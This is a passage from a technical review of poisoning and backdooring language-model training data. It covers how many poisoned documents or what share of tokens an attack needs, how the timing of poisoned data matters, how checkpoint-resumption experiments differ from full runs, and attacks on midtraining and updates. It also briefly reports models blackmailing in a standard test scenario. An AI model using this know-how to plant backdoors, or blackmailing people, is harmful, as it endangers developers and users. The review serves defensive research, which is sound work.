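Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1,

where ε is the poisoned share of tokens. A Δ of 0.02 means that perplexity on clean text is 2% higher. Over the rates they tested, the rise approximately followed a power law,

Δ(ε) ≈ C εᵃ.

The exponent *a* determines how quickly the damage grows with the rate. Raising the rate tenfold multiplies the damage by 10 if *a* is 1, by about 3 if *a* is 0.5, and by 100 if *a* is 2.

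By a standard argument, the exponent should be exactly 2. Training on mixed data minimises a weighted average of two losses, (1 − ε) times the loss on clean text plus ε times the loss on poisoned text. Without poison, a fully trained model is at the minimum of the clean loss. A small share of poison moves the minimum of the mixed loss away from that point by a distance proportional to ε. Near a smooth minimum, the clean loss rises with the square of the distance. The increase in clean loss is therefore proportional to ε², so doubling the poisoned share quadruples it.

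A real training run stops before it reaches the minimum of the loss, when the gradient is not yet zero. This adds a term proportional to ε, so the exponent could be 1. Other whole-number exponents are possible in special cases, but smooth losses don't produce fractional exponents.

The fitted exponents were fractional and changed during training. A sum of an ε term and an ε² term can look like a fractional power over a short range of rates, so the fit alone does not prove anything unusual. Halder and colleagues argue that a linear term cannot explain the exponents in their larger models and propose a different cause.

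Their explanation starts from directions in which changing the weights barely affects the loss. Training moves slowly along these flat directions, and when it ends, the model has not finished learning from the clean text there. Poison also has its largest effect on the weights in the same directions. As training time *T* grows, they expect the unfinished clean learning to shrink as *T*^−β and the influence of the poison to grow as *T*^γ. At the training time when the two effects balance, the exponent is

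*a* = 2β / (β + γ).

If β is twice γ, for instance, the exponent is 4/3. It returns to 2 only when β is very large, which means the model finishes its clean learning almost immediately.

To check the premise, they measured the curvature of the loss in a model of about 168 million parameters and found evidence of the many nearly flat directions on which the argument depends. The assumption that real training runs last about as long as the balance time is weaker. They present it as a modelling assumption, since the balance time depends on quantities that nobody controls directly.

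The drift makes the law hard to use for prediction, because a developer couldn't take the exponent *a* from a small model, or from halfway through a run, and apply it to a finished large model. They report that the exponent starts near 1, then falls towards zero in the smaller models and rises in the larger ones as training continues. At the end of the planned training, both *a* and *C* were higher in larger models. These differences partly offset each other, because a higher *C* means more damage at any given rate, while a higher *a* makes the damage shrink faster as the rate falls.

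The comparison between sizes also has a complication like the one in the backdoor experiment, because the number of tokens per parameter varied. The training budgets came from an older rule for dividing computation between model size and data, and the ratio fell from about 64 for the smallest model to 21 for the 774-million-parameter one, then rose to 31 for the largest. Since the exponent depends on how long a model has trained, this variation could explain some of the apparent effect of size.

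These results don't contradict the backdoor experiment, even though both used gibberish as poison. The backdoor experiment measured what happens when the trigger is present, while these results measure how well the model handles everything else. Clean text gives the model many examples of ordinary language but almost none of the trigger. An exactly solvable model in the same paper by Halder and colleagues illustrates why this could matter. One poisoned example can dominate a feature of the data when each feature has only a few clean examples, but when each has many, the clean examples outweigh the poison and the damage spreads thinly. A rare trigger is close to an extreme version of the first case, although the paper does not apply the model to backdoors.

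Halder and colleagues deliberately used higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies do, and they warn that the power law may not extend to arbitrarily low rates. If it did, with an exponent of 1, 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens would do about 1/620 as much general damage as a 0.1% rate.

### Choosing and reporting a budget

For a backdoor with a rare trigger, the number of poisoned samples is the better measure of how much poison the attacker needs, at least up to twice the compute-optimal amount of training data. For an attack that lowers the model's general quality, the share of poisoned tokens is the better measure, so large corpora are much harder to attack this way. Poisoning 0.1% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would take about 200 million comments of 50 tokens each. If each page had a 0.13% chance of being included in the corpus, the attacker would have to try about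 150 billion pages, more than half the number of documents that the Olmo team started from.

Planted claims that need no trigger probably fall somewhere in between. Clean text about the same subject competes with them, so the share that matters may be the poisoned fraction of the corpus's text on that subject. A false claim might compete with a dozen accurate pages if it is about a small museum, or with millions if it is about a large company. Neither the backdoor runs nor the measurements of general quality test this.

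A paper on any of these attacks should report the poison count, the number of poisoned tokens, the poison rate (with its unit) and how often the model sees each sample. Readers can't infer the length of the samples from the count alone, or the size of the corpus from the rate alone. Hu and colleagues tested poison rates as low as 0.0005%, which is 500,000 tokens in their corpus. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents, but the similarity is hard to see when one paper gives a percentage and the other a count.

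Repetition is the easiest of the four to overlook. In the from-scratch benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the attacker has 500 poisoned pictures, but the victim trains for 200 passes over the data, so it processes poisoned pictures 100,000 times. Hu and colleagues trained on their corpus only once, so 500 poisoned samples in their experiment would be processed only 500 times. The number of distinct samples measures how much the attacker has to write, and the number of exposures measures how much poisoned training the model received.

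## Resuming a saved checkpoint in place of a full pre-training run

Souly and colleagues used only gibberish poison in their 72 from-scratch runs. They judged full runs too expensive for testing the switch from English to German and for varying how the poison arrived, so they resumed pre-training from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a partly trained model. Their model, the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, takes 143,000 steps to train in full. A 300-step continuation uses about 1/477 as much compute, so hundreds of variations can be run with the compute needed for one full run.

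Resuming from a checkpoint saves compute, but this is useful only if the resumed training behaves like the same part of the original run. That depends on how much of the original set-up the experimenter restores and on whether the poisoned data is introduced as it would be in a full run.

### What the experimenter has to restore

Resuming training from a checkpoint requires more than the saved weights, because the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, also carries information from one step to the next. The usual choice, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second to get each update. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, warn that if these averages are reset, the first few batches have far too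 much influence.

In one set of runs for *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues reset the optimiser, and training was unstable at first. They attribute the weak effect of passages that the model saw only once, at the very start, to this instability. Much of a short poisoning test could fall within such a period.

It is unclear whether outsiders can restore Pythia's optimiser state. Souly and colleagues report that they loaded the saved state, but *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that the Pythia models don't come with one. Souly and colleagues thank EleutherAI, the research group that made Pythia, for help with the models, so they may have had files that are not in the ordinary release. As a workaround in some of their runs, Huang and colleagues trained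 forward from an earlier checkpoint with a fresh optimiser and kept the averages it had built up by the checkpoint they wanted.

The batch size should also stay the same, because a poisoned sequence affects the update more in a small batch than in a large one. The clean text should come from the same mixture, ideally from the batches that the original run used next. Chang and colleagues could do this because the developers of OLMo, the predecessor of Olmo 3, publish the order of their training data. The learning rate should continue where the schedule left off, since it affects how far a poisoned batch moves the weights and how quickly later batches overwrite the change.

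Souly and colleagues kept almost all of Pythia's settings, including its batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each. In some tests they replaced the learning-rate schedule with a fixed rate.

### Poison density and frequency in the Pythia runs

The main tests start at step 71,000, about halfway through the original run. To make a poisoned sample, Souly and colleagues inserted three Latin-looking words at a random point in an English text and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

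The researchers varied the density of poisoned batches, meaning the share of sequences in each batch that contain poison (10%, 25% or 50%), and their frequency (every step, every second step or every fifth). They describe runs of 100 steps in the method, but runs of 300 steps where they report poison rates of 0.1% to 5% of sequences. The listed densities and frequencies give overall poison rates of 2% to 50%, so the two descriptions probably refer to different sets of runs.

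In the 300-step runs, models trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, even though reaching that number took about 50 times as much text at the lowest poisoning rate as at the highest. At a fixed density, the frequency of poisoned batches also made little difference to the number of poisoned samples needed.

When poisoned samples were packed more densely into batches, the attack needed more of them in total but succeeded in slightly fewer steps. This fits Souly and colleagues' guess that the number of successive updates matters, since a batch produces only one update however many poisoned sequences it contains. In a half-poisoned batch, 512 sequences push the weights in much the same direction, and most of them may add little. Souly and colleagues don't expect this effect to matter in a real attack, where few poisoned samples would share a batch.

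### Early, middle and late checkpoints

Souly and colleagues also tested whether training a model on more clean text makes it harder to poison. They took checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 (about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens) and trained each on ten batches of only poisoned samples. They used the same fixed learning rate for all three, the very low one from step 142,000, so that different rates would not hide an effect of the clean text. All three models reached a high attack success rate after four batches, or 4,096 poisoned samples.

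They then repeated the test with each checkpoint's original learning rate. The attack took roughly the same number of batches, but the results were noisier at step 35,000, where the rate was higher.

Clean accuracy did not change in the fixed-rate tests. Near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat but recovered quickly once training returned to clean text, so a test that stops right after the poisoned data can make a backdoor look less precise than it would be after more clean training. A model trained on five poisoned batches and then 995 clean ones scored within one percentage point of the clean model on each of eight standard benchmarks.

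This is good evidence that first training a model on four times as much clean text does not protect it against a sudden burst of poison. It is weaker evidence about dilution, because all the clean text came before the poison, whereas in a real run much of it would come between the poisoned samples.

The earliest of these checkpoints may also be too late to show a difference. Huang and colleagues inserted passages into smaller Pythia models at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000, and found that later checkpoints memorised longer stretches. Chang and colleagues compared OLMo checkpoints from about 170 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens and found no significant change in how much the model learned from each exposure. A model's ability to learn from inserted text might therefore rise early in training and then level off, although the two studies measured different things. A test that resumes from mid-training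 skips this early phase. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* reports that Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model did much of its memorising in that phase.

The checkpoint result applies only to behaviour after the trigger. In Halder and colleagues' from-scratch runs, language-switch poison damaged the model's handling of clean text to a degree that depended on how far training had progressed.

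A checkpoint from midway through a run also differs from a finished model trained on the same amount of data. *EvoLM* (2025) compares checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run with models from complete runs of 20 and 40 billion tokens. The checkpoints did consistently worse on general tests and on mathematics, partly because their learning rate had not yet come down. The Pythia checkpoint at step 71,000 is therefore a poor substitute for a model that a developer trained on 149 billion tokens and released.

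### How far apart the poisoned samples arrive

With 1,024 sequences in a batch, poisoning 0.1% of sequences means an average of about one poisoned sample per step. If an attacker planted 250 samples across the whole Pythia run, one would appear about every 570 steps.

| Setting | Average arrival of poisoned samples |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint comparison | 1,024 per step |
| Density and frequency tests (2% to 50%) | 20 to 512 per step |
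| 300-step runs (0.1% to 5%) | 1 to 51 per step |
| 250 samples across the full Pythia run | 1 every 572 steps |
| 250 samples across the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 run | 1 every 5,600 steps |

If 250 poisoned samples were spread across the full Pythia run, a 300-step excerpt would contain half a poisoned sample on average, and more than half of such excerpts would contain none. An experimenter who wants to see any effect in 300 steps therefore has to use a much higher poisoning rate. The number of poisoned samples needed stayed about the same over a fiftyfold range of rates, but even the lowest of those rates is nearly 600 times the rate in the full run.

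At one sample per step, the model has almost no time to forget between exposures, and the optimiser is still applying one sample when the next arrives. With the settings that Chang and colleagues used, a batch's contribution to the running average of gradients shrinks by a tenth at every step, so it takes about 50 steps to fall to half a percent of its initial size (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). The effects of dozens of samples therefore overlap in a 300-step test, whereas in the full run each sample's effect would have to last until the next sample.

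### Forgetting between exposures

Chang and colleagues measured how much of an inserted passage's effect survives further training. They resumed OLMo models with the optimiser and schedule restored, and inserted passages about invented people and events, such as a government of Mars. The models saw some passages ten times, once every 100 steps, and then trained on clean text for another 1,500 steps. Each exposure raised the probability of the correct answer to a question about the passage. The gain then shrank, but some of it usually remained at the next exposure, so the gains accumulated.

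The share of the gain that a model retained fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps *t* since its peak:

R(t) ≈ a × log₁₀(t₀ / t),

where *t₀* is the point at which nothing is left. For exact repeats in the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens, their fitted values correspond to an *a* of about 0.25 and a *t₀* of about 25,000 steps, or 105 billion tokens. By this formula, the model keeps about 85% of the gain after 10 steps, 41% after 570 and 16% after 5,600. The last figure and *t₀* itself are extrapolations, since the measurements stopped long before then.

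If a fact recurs less often than once every *t₀* steps, the model forgets each exposure before the next and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call this limit the learnability threshold. On these numbers, 250 samples would recur often enough to stay within the limit even in a run as long as Olmo 3's, so forgetting would weaken the attack but not rule it out.

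The limit depends on the training settings, though. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure had a larger immediate effect but the model forgot it sooner, and the limit fell to about 3 billion tokens. They also reset the optimiser in those runs, so the batch size may not explain the whole difference.

The learning rate also affects how quickly a checkpoint forgets. The latest OLMo checkpoint forgot repeated passages more slowly than the earlier ones, but the difference disappeared when all of them trained at the same constant rate. In the fixed-rate Pythia test, Souly and colleagues used the lowest rate for every checkpoint. This isolated how quickly a model learns the backdoor, but probably made earlier checkpoints forget it more slowly than they would at their normal rates.

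A model retains very little from a single exposure. Huang and colleagues showed the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model a 256-token passage once, and even at the peak, with a small batch of 128, it could reproduce only about 12 tokens in a row. They used a fresh optimiser, which if anything should have exaggerated the effect. Learning to switch languages is a different task from reciting a passage, but a backdoor would also have to build up from many small gains if the poisoned examples were spaced as they would be in a full pre-training run.

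Spacing poisoned examples widely may help the attacker somewhat. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) planted benchmark questions in the training data of small models and found that the models remembered them best when the repeats were spread evenly through the run. Repeats that fell near the end had less effect.

They also inserted whole benchmarks four times into the training data of a half-trained OLMo-7B, which raised its accuracy on them by 17 percentage points. After 25,000 more steps, 87% of the gain had disappeared. In the small models, forgetting depended on new text, and it levelled off when training repeated the same 100 million tokens.

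Weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step to keep training stable, is part of the cause. If γ is the learning rate and λ the weight-decay setting, each step multiplies what remains of an old update by (1 − γλ). At Olmo 3's peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a common λ of 0.1, 99% of an update's direct contribution remains after 300 steps, 85% after 5,600 and 5% after 100,000. A 300-step test would therefore miss almost all of this loss. Bordt and colleagues found that actual forgetting was faster than this calculation predicts.

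In the from-scratch gibberish runs, 250 documents worked even when they were about a billion tokens apart on average, which is the best evidence that long gaps don't stop a backdoor. In the full Pythia run, 250 samples would be similarly spaced, at 1.2 billion tokens apart. But nobody has tested language switching at that spacing, and its resumed runs can't show whether it would work there.

### Steady and rising poison schedules

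*Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the schedule can matter for protein models, which learn to predict the next amino acid in a protein much as a language model predicts the next token. The researchers trained two types of 300-million-parameter model from scratch and planted a backdoor that makes the model follow a short trigger with a chosen sequence. They counted an output as a success if it reproduced at least 90% of that sequence.

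With a steady 1% of samples poisoned, the attack worked in most triggered tests after about 5,000 to 12,500 poisoned samples. With a rising schedule, which put more of the poison towards the end and reached 0.1% of all samples, the attack needed only about 200 to 1,000 poisoned samples.

The same models and behaviours thus needed roughly ten times fewer samples under one schedule than under the other, which is evidence against a fixed count that holds for any schedule. Koilakos and colleagues suggest that, under the rising schedule, the models had trained for longer by the time most of the poison arrived, and that more of the poison was recent at the time of the test. They did not separate these explanations, and the two schedules also differed in density and total dose.

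The early phase of training could account for much of the difference. At a steady 1%, a model has trained on only 500,000 sequences by its 5,000th poisoned sample, and may not yet have learned enough about proteins to learn the rule easily. This would fit the weaker memorisation Huang and colleagues saw in early Pythia checkpoints. If so, a test that starts from a half-trained model can underestimate how many samples an attacker needs when the poison is spread from the first step.

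Wei and colleagues tested the effect of timing by inserting passages during only part of a 100-billion-token training run. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the passages only in the first quarter retained none of them at the end. A model trained on them only in the last quarter retained more than one trained on them throughout. This seems to conflict with Bordt and colleagues' finding that evenly spread repeats work best, but Wei and colleagues packed every copy into one quarter, which made the repeats four times as dense, while Bordt and colleagues compared questions whose positions varied by chance.

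In a resumed test, as in the last-quarter condition, the poison is dense and the experimenter measures its effect soon afterwards. If backdoors behave like these passages, the attack will tend to look stronger in such a test than it would with the same number of samples spread over a whole run.

### When a resumed run is a fair substitute

Resuming a checkpoint is a fair substitute for a full run when the claim is about a short burst of poison, or about which of two kinds of poison works better under identical conditions. It is also useful for choosing what to test in a full run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained an intermediate checkpoint for a few steps to check whether several planned experiments would interfere with each other in the same run. They considered the method suitable for all ten of their experiments except a test of verbatim memorisation.

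A 300-step continuation can't establish the smallest number of samples that would backdoor a full run, because it leaves out the long gaps between poisoned samples. A continuation with ten exposures at the natural Pythia spacing would include some of those gaps. It would take about 5,700 steps, or 4% of the full run, and process about 12 billion tokens. That is slightly more tokens than Chang and colleagues covered in their 2,500-step continuations of OLMo, which took about three days on eight A100 graphics processors. Ten samples would probably not produce a working backdoor, but the experimenter could measure the effect of each one and how much of it remains at the next exposure.

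A small from-scratch experiment could then check whether the short test predicts the result of a full run. It could use a 160-million-parameter model, the smallest that Huang and colleagues studied, and train it for all 143,000 steps with Pythia's batch size, so that the spacing stays the same. One such run takes about 1/43 of the computation of the 6.9-billion-parameter run, or as much as eleven 300-step continuations of that larger model. The experiment needs three versions:

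- One model sees the poisoned samples at random points throughout the run.
- Another sees the same number within 300 steps at the halfway point.
- A control model sees no poison.

The experimenter would also resume the control from its halfway checkpoint and run the same 300 poisoned steps. If the result matches the second model at that step, resuming restored the original training conditions well enough. The more important comparison is between the second model right after its poisoned steps and the first model at the end of its run. If their attack success rates agree at several poison counts, the short test predicts that behaviour well.

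A small model makes this a demanding test. Bordt and colleagues found that the forgetting curves of a 1-billion- and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model matched when they allowed the larger one 5.9 times as many tokens, the ratio of their sizes. If that pattern holds, the 160-million-parameter model would forget about 43 times as fast as the 6.9-billion-parameter one. A backdoor that survives the long gaps in the small model would therefore probably survive them in the large one. A failure would be harder to interpret and a reason to repeat the test with the next larger model.

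Several tests could share one training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 210 billion tokens. One successfully planted a backdoor that makes the model reveal its prompt. Together the experiments changed 1.8% of the training tokens, yet accuracy on 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions was 55.2%, against 55.5% for the unmodified model. Backdoors with different triggers and spacings could be combined in the same way. But Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that experiments on similar behaviours may affect each other, so at least one run should contain a single backdoor for comparison.

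## Midtraining and continual pre-training as targets

Training a finished model on partly poisoned text is a poor substitute for a full pre-training run, but it may be a good test of attacks on later training stages. Developers train finished models further when they update them, so attackers can target midtraining and continual pre-training directly. The attackers who can reach these stages are not always the ones who can reach pre-training.

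The most likely attacker on an update is someone who publishes text about the topics the update is meant to cover, such as a recent event or a new version of a software library. It is harder for an outsider to get text into midtraining data, because the text would have to survive a further selection of web pages or be included in the material that other models rewrite.

Someone attacking an update can also test the poison in advance, because the model already exists. If its weights are public, the attacker can download them, train on several versions of the poison and publish the version that works best. Feature collision attacks on image classifiers depend on similar access to an existing model. No one seems to have measured how much this testing would help against a language model.

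### Starting from a finished model

A finished model has already learned several languages, many facts and often a chat format. This should help an attacker whose poison builds on that knowledge. For example, a few hundred documents could hardly teach a model to switch into German if it hadn't already learned the language. Prior training should hinder an attacker who wants to replace a fact that appeared thousands of times in the training data, but not one who inserts a false claim about last month's news, which the model hasn't been trained on. Studies of memorisation don't show a simple trend with training time. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on training dynamics, cites evidence that models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through training and that memorisation rises sharply again at the end.

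The learning rate usually rises at the start of these stages and then falls. Olmo 3's midtraining, for example, began at seven times the rate at which its pre-training ended. A poisoned batch early in midtraining therefore moves the weights further than it would have at the end of pre-training. The clean batches that follow also move the weights further, so they may overwrite the poison sooner. As the rate falls to zero, later batches change the weights less, which should preserve whatever the model has learned by then. On balance, the schedule probably favours an attacker whose documents arrive while the rate is still high. Nobody seems to have measured this with poison in a real update. The nearest evidence comes from the Pythia checkpoints, where Souly and colleagues needed roughly the same number of poisoned batches at a very low rate as at each checkpoint's original rate.

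Replaying old data should make poisoning harder. It lowers the poisoned share of the update and trains the model again on earlier material, including true statements that contradict the poison. The old data doesn't mention new subjects, so replay gives no such protection for them. No poisoning experiment seems to have compared the same update with and without replay.

Poison added in these stages is followed by less training on clean data than poison added during most of pre-training. Poison in midtraining still has to survive post-training, but poison in an update may face no further training if the developer updates the released assistant directly. This shorter period of clean training should help the attacker. There is more evidence for this difference than for the others, though most of the evidence comes from text that models memorise. Wei and colleagues found that a model retained nothing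 from passages it saw only in the first quarter of training. Bordt and Pawelczyk added a faint numerical watermark to some of their training text and could detect it more reliably when the model had seen the text late in the run.

### The same 250 documents in a smaller corpus

An update is also much smaller than a pre-training corpus, so the same amount of poison makes up a larger share of it. The table below uses the 250 gibberish documents of about 1,680 tokens each, and its last column also uses the batch size from Olmo 3's pre-training.

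| Corpus | Poisoned share of tokens | Average gap between poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1-billion-token update | 0.042% | 1 step |
| 10-billion-token update | 0.0042% | 10 steps |
| 100 billion tokens of midtraining | 0.00042% | 95 steps |
| 10 trillion tokens of pre-training | 0.0000042% | 9,500 steps |

The same 250 poisoned documents make up a share of the 10-billion-token update that is 1,000 times their share of the pre-training corpus. If an attack's success depends on that share, the attacker would need 250,000 documents in pre-training to match it, but if only the number of documents matters, 250 would either work in both stages or fail in both.

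The gaps between documents could still matter. By Chang and colleagues' forgetting formula, a model would still have about 85% of what it gained from one document when it reached the next in the 10-billion-token update, and about 10% in pre-training. These figures are rough because the formula describes exact repeats of invented facts, and the pre-training figure extrapolates far beyond the measurements.

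The comparison also holds only if all 250 documents get into both corpora. If a new crawl contains 100 billion tokens after filtering and the developer trains on a random tenth of them, only about 25 of the 250 documents would reach the model. The poisoned share would be the same as in the whole crawl, but an attacker who needed 250 documents in the update would have to get 2,500 through the filters. A small update can therefore be harder to poison than a large one if the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share.

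It isn't known whether the constant-count result carries over to updates. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data in both from-scratch training and fine-tuning, so a different result at a stage between them would be a little surprising. But their experiments did not combine a rewarmed learning rate, replay and a large body of new text. Hu and colleagues list the effect of a midtraining phase on their backdoor as unknown. Nobody seems to have tested a fixed number of poisoned documents in updates of different sizes.

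### Overwriting familiar facts in Qwen2.5

The closest direct test of poisoned updates uses false facts. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pre-training of four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They chose 52 items of general knowledge and paired each true answer with a plausible false one, such as Marseille for the capital of France or 78 for the atomic number of gold. They wrote each version in several styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries.

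Training lasted 12,000 steps, each with four sequences of up to 256 tokens, so the update used at most about 12 million tokens. The learning rate rose to 10⁻⁴ over 200 steps and then fell on a cosine schedule. The experimenters varied the share of training examples that gave the false answer. At 10%, the models gave the false answer in 5–9% of tests. At 50%, they gave it in 27–33%, and at 90% and 100%, they gave it in more than 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. Typically, another 25–35% of answers matched neither the true answer nor the false one.

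Poisoning flips over 55% of responses only at rates of 90% and 100%, although the abstract gives that figure for "moderate poisoning (50–100%)".

The share of false answers roughly matched the share of false claims in the update. When 10% of the claims were false, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 8% false and 64% true answers, so 11% of its clear answers were false. At 50%, the published ranges imply that between 36% and 51% of clear answers were false. Knowledge from the original pre-training seems to have given the models little protection. Churina and colleagues even found larger shifts for concrete, widely known facts than for specialised ones.

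These percentages are not comparable with the 0.0042% in the worked example, because the update contained only statements of the 52 tested facts, with no replay and no other new text. A share of 10% therefore means one false statement for every nine true ones about the same facts. If nobody else had written about a subject, an attacker could supply a very high share of the statements about it with a handful of documents. For the capital of France, an attacker would have to compete with every other page in the update that mentions it.

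The facts also appeared far more often than they would in a normal update. With four sequences per step, each fact appeared about once every 13 steps, with at most 13,000 tokens between appearances. The 250 documents in a 10-billion-token update would be 40 million tokens apart, about 3,000 times as far. When all the statements were false, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 77 false statements of each fact if the facts were evenly mixed. Churina and colleagues equate this with about 100,000 tokens, although 1,000 steps of the size they used could contain up to a million.

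The experiment shows that more next-token training can overwrite even very familiar facts in a finished model. It also suggests that true statements in the update give some protection when they far outnumber the false ones. A developer can't use it to estimate how many false documents would corrupt an ordinary update, because the number of false documents and their share of the data rose together, and the update contained no unrelated text to dilute them.

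It also does not show that a developer would fail to notice. The abstract says overall performance did not degrade, but scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell severely at every proportion of poisoned data and only modestly in a control run without poison. Longer training also damaged the models' writing. Early on, the 7-billion-parameter model could give a fluent justification for 5 × 6 = 25, but later it repeated the equation ten times. A model in that state would fail ordinary checks before release, though an update with plenty of normal text might not cause the same damage.

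### Evidence on when the data arrives

The most controlled comparison of training stages comes from research on AI behaviour that involved no attacker. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated millions of documents in which AI systems behave either well or badly in high-stakes situations. They included these in the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models, which trained on 500 billion tokens in pre-training and 50 billion in midtraining. They then tested the models on questions that each offered one good and one bad course of action.

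Some models were trained on the synthetic documents throughout training, at about 1% of all tokens, or 5.5 billion. Others were trained on 500 million tokens of them during midtraining only, again about 1% of the tokens in that stage. The last group was trained on the same 500 million tokens after midtraining, in a 1-billion-token update whose other half was replay data.

Before post-training, synthetic documents introduced later in training changed the models' answers more, for better or worse, even though models that received them late saw only one-eleventh as much synthetic text. This pattern was less clear after post-training. Models trained on documents about good behaviour throughout chose the bad action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for those trained on them only in the final update.

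The documents about bad behaviour are closer to poison, and inserting them late seems to have had a clearer advantage. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model, while some of the later insertions left a lasting increase in bad choices. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Each condition had only one training run, so the result could also be partly chance.

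The midtraining and update groups saw the same amount of synthetic text, but it made up 1% of the data in midtraining and 50% in the update. Comparing them is the closest available test, at these stages, of whether the number of documents or their share of the data matters. In models whose other training data had been filtered to remove most discussion of AI, documents about good behaviour cut the rate of bad choices from 31% to 2.3% in midtraining and 2.8% in the update. These similar results give only limited support to the idea that the number of documents needed is constant, because both rates are close to zero and most of the change came early in midtraining, so a much smaller dose might have been enough at either share. The dose was about 1,200 times the size of the 250 poisoned documents.

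Timing effects can depend on how researchers test the model. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and added safety data from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or not at all. The safety data included rewritten harmful pages, examples of refusals and, in some runs, a tag that marked harmful text. Models that received safety data after 20% or 60% of training were the safest under ordinary sampling, but those that received it from the start did best when a search method used the tag to discard risky continuations.

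An earlier start also meant more safety data, so timing and dose changed together. Sam and colleagues point out that more data did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing had some effect of its own. Their experiment still provides little evidence about an attack on midtraining, because safety data continued to the end of the run in every model that received it. Even with the latest start, it covered the final 40% of the run, a far larger share than midtraining takes up in Olmo 3's training.

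The effect of timing can depend on the share of new data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) found that a high proportion of code improved a model's performance on code when midtraining began early but hurt it when midtraining began late. If a poisoning study compares several start times at a single poison rate, its ranking of them might therefore not hold at other rates.

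### Synthetic documents as a stand-in for earlier training

To study what a model would do if it had learned a claim in pre-training, researchers often use a shortcut called synthetic document fine-tuning, in which they generate many documents that present the claim as true and train a finished model on them. Despite its name, the method uses the next-token objective of pre-training. Hu and colleagues used the idea to create poison that states the trigger and the command as ordinary facts. In their largest model, with a file path as the trigger, this poison had a final attack success rate of 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for poison that imitated conversations.

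*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on such documents, warns that placing them late in training could bias the results. The documents might have an unusually large effect because the model learns them last, or a smaller effect than if they had been spread throughout pre-training.

In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) compared the shortcut with a real midtraining run. For the midtraining run, they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on a mix of ordinary web text and documents about an AI that cares about animal welfare, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. For the shortcut, they took a matching, already post-trained model and trained it on only the animal-welfare documents.

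| Measure | No synthetic documents | Midtraining, then post-training | Finished model trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the planted behaviour (0–100) | 29 | 46 | 66 |
| Belief that the documents' invented entities are real | 53% | 94–95% | 94–95% |
| Accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) | 82% | 92% | 3% |

The shortcut was a good substitute for midtraining when measuring what the model believed. But it increased the planted behaviour more than twice as much as midtraining did, and the model lost nearly all its ability to do mathematics. The model also became much more likely to accept unrelated made-up entities as real, which hardly happened with midtraining. Some of the damage may come from the lack of replay, because the midtraining run included ordinary text and the shortcut did not.

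This shortcut may be close to the real procedure for updates, since a developer who trains a released assistant directly on new text does much the same thing, probably with replay. A developer who updates the base model and then repeats post-training is closer to the midtraining column. A poisoning study should specify which of the two it represents, because the same documents could look much stronger in one than in the other.

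Nutter and colleagues propose a third method, which they call grafting. They train the base model on the documents and then add the resulting change in weights, Δ, to the finished model:

grafted model = base model + Δ + (finished model − base model).

Grafting does less damage than the shortcut and needs no new post-training, but it can't show how much of midtraining's effect post-training would have erased. The researchers tried it on a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that another team had midtrained on documents about good AI behaviour. Before post-training, that model never blackmailed anyone in a standard test scenario, while a control did so in 19% of tests. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the rates were 32.5% for the midtrained model and 45% for the control. The grafted version blackmailed in only 0.2% of tests. A graft of poisoned weights could likewise overstate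 how much of a midtraining attack survives post-training.

A small amount of fine-tuning data can reverse behaviour planted in midtraining. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed the charter about as often in conversation. Similarly, a preference planted by an attacker could survive ordinary fine-tuning but be lost if a few examples happen to contradict it. A backdoor with a rare trigger is less likely to be lost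 this way, because clean examples almost never contain the trigger.

### A faithful test of continual pre-training

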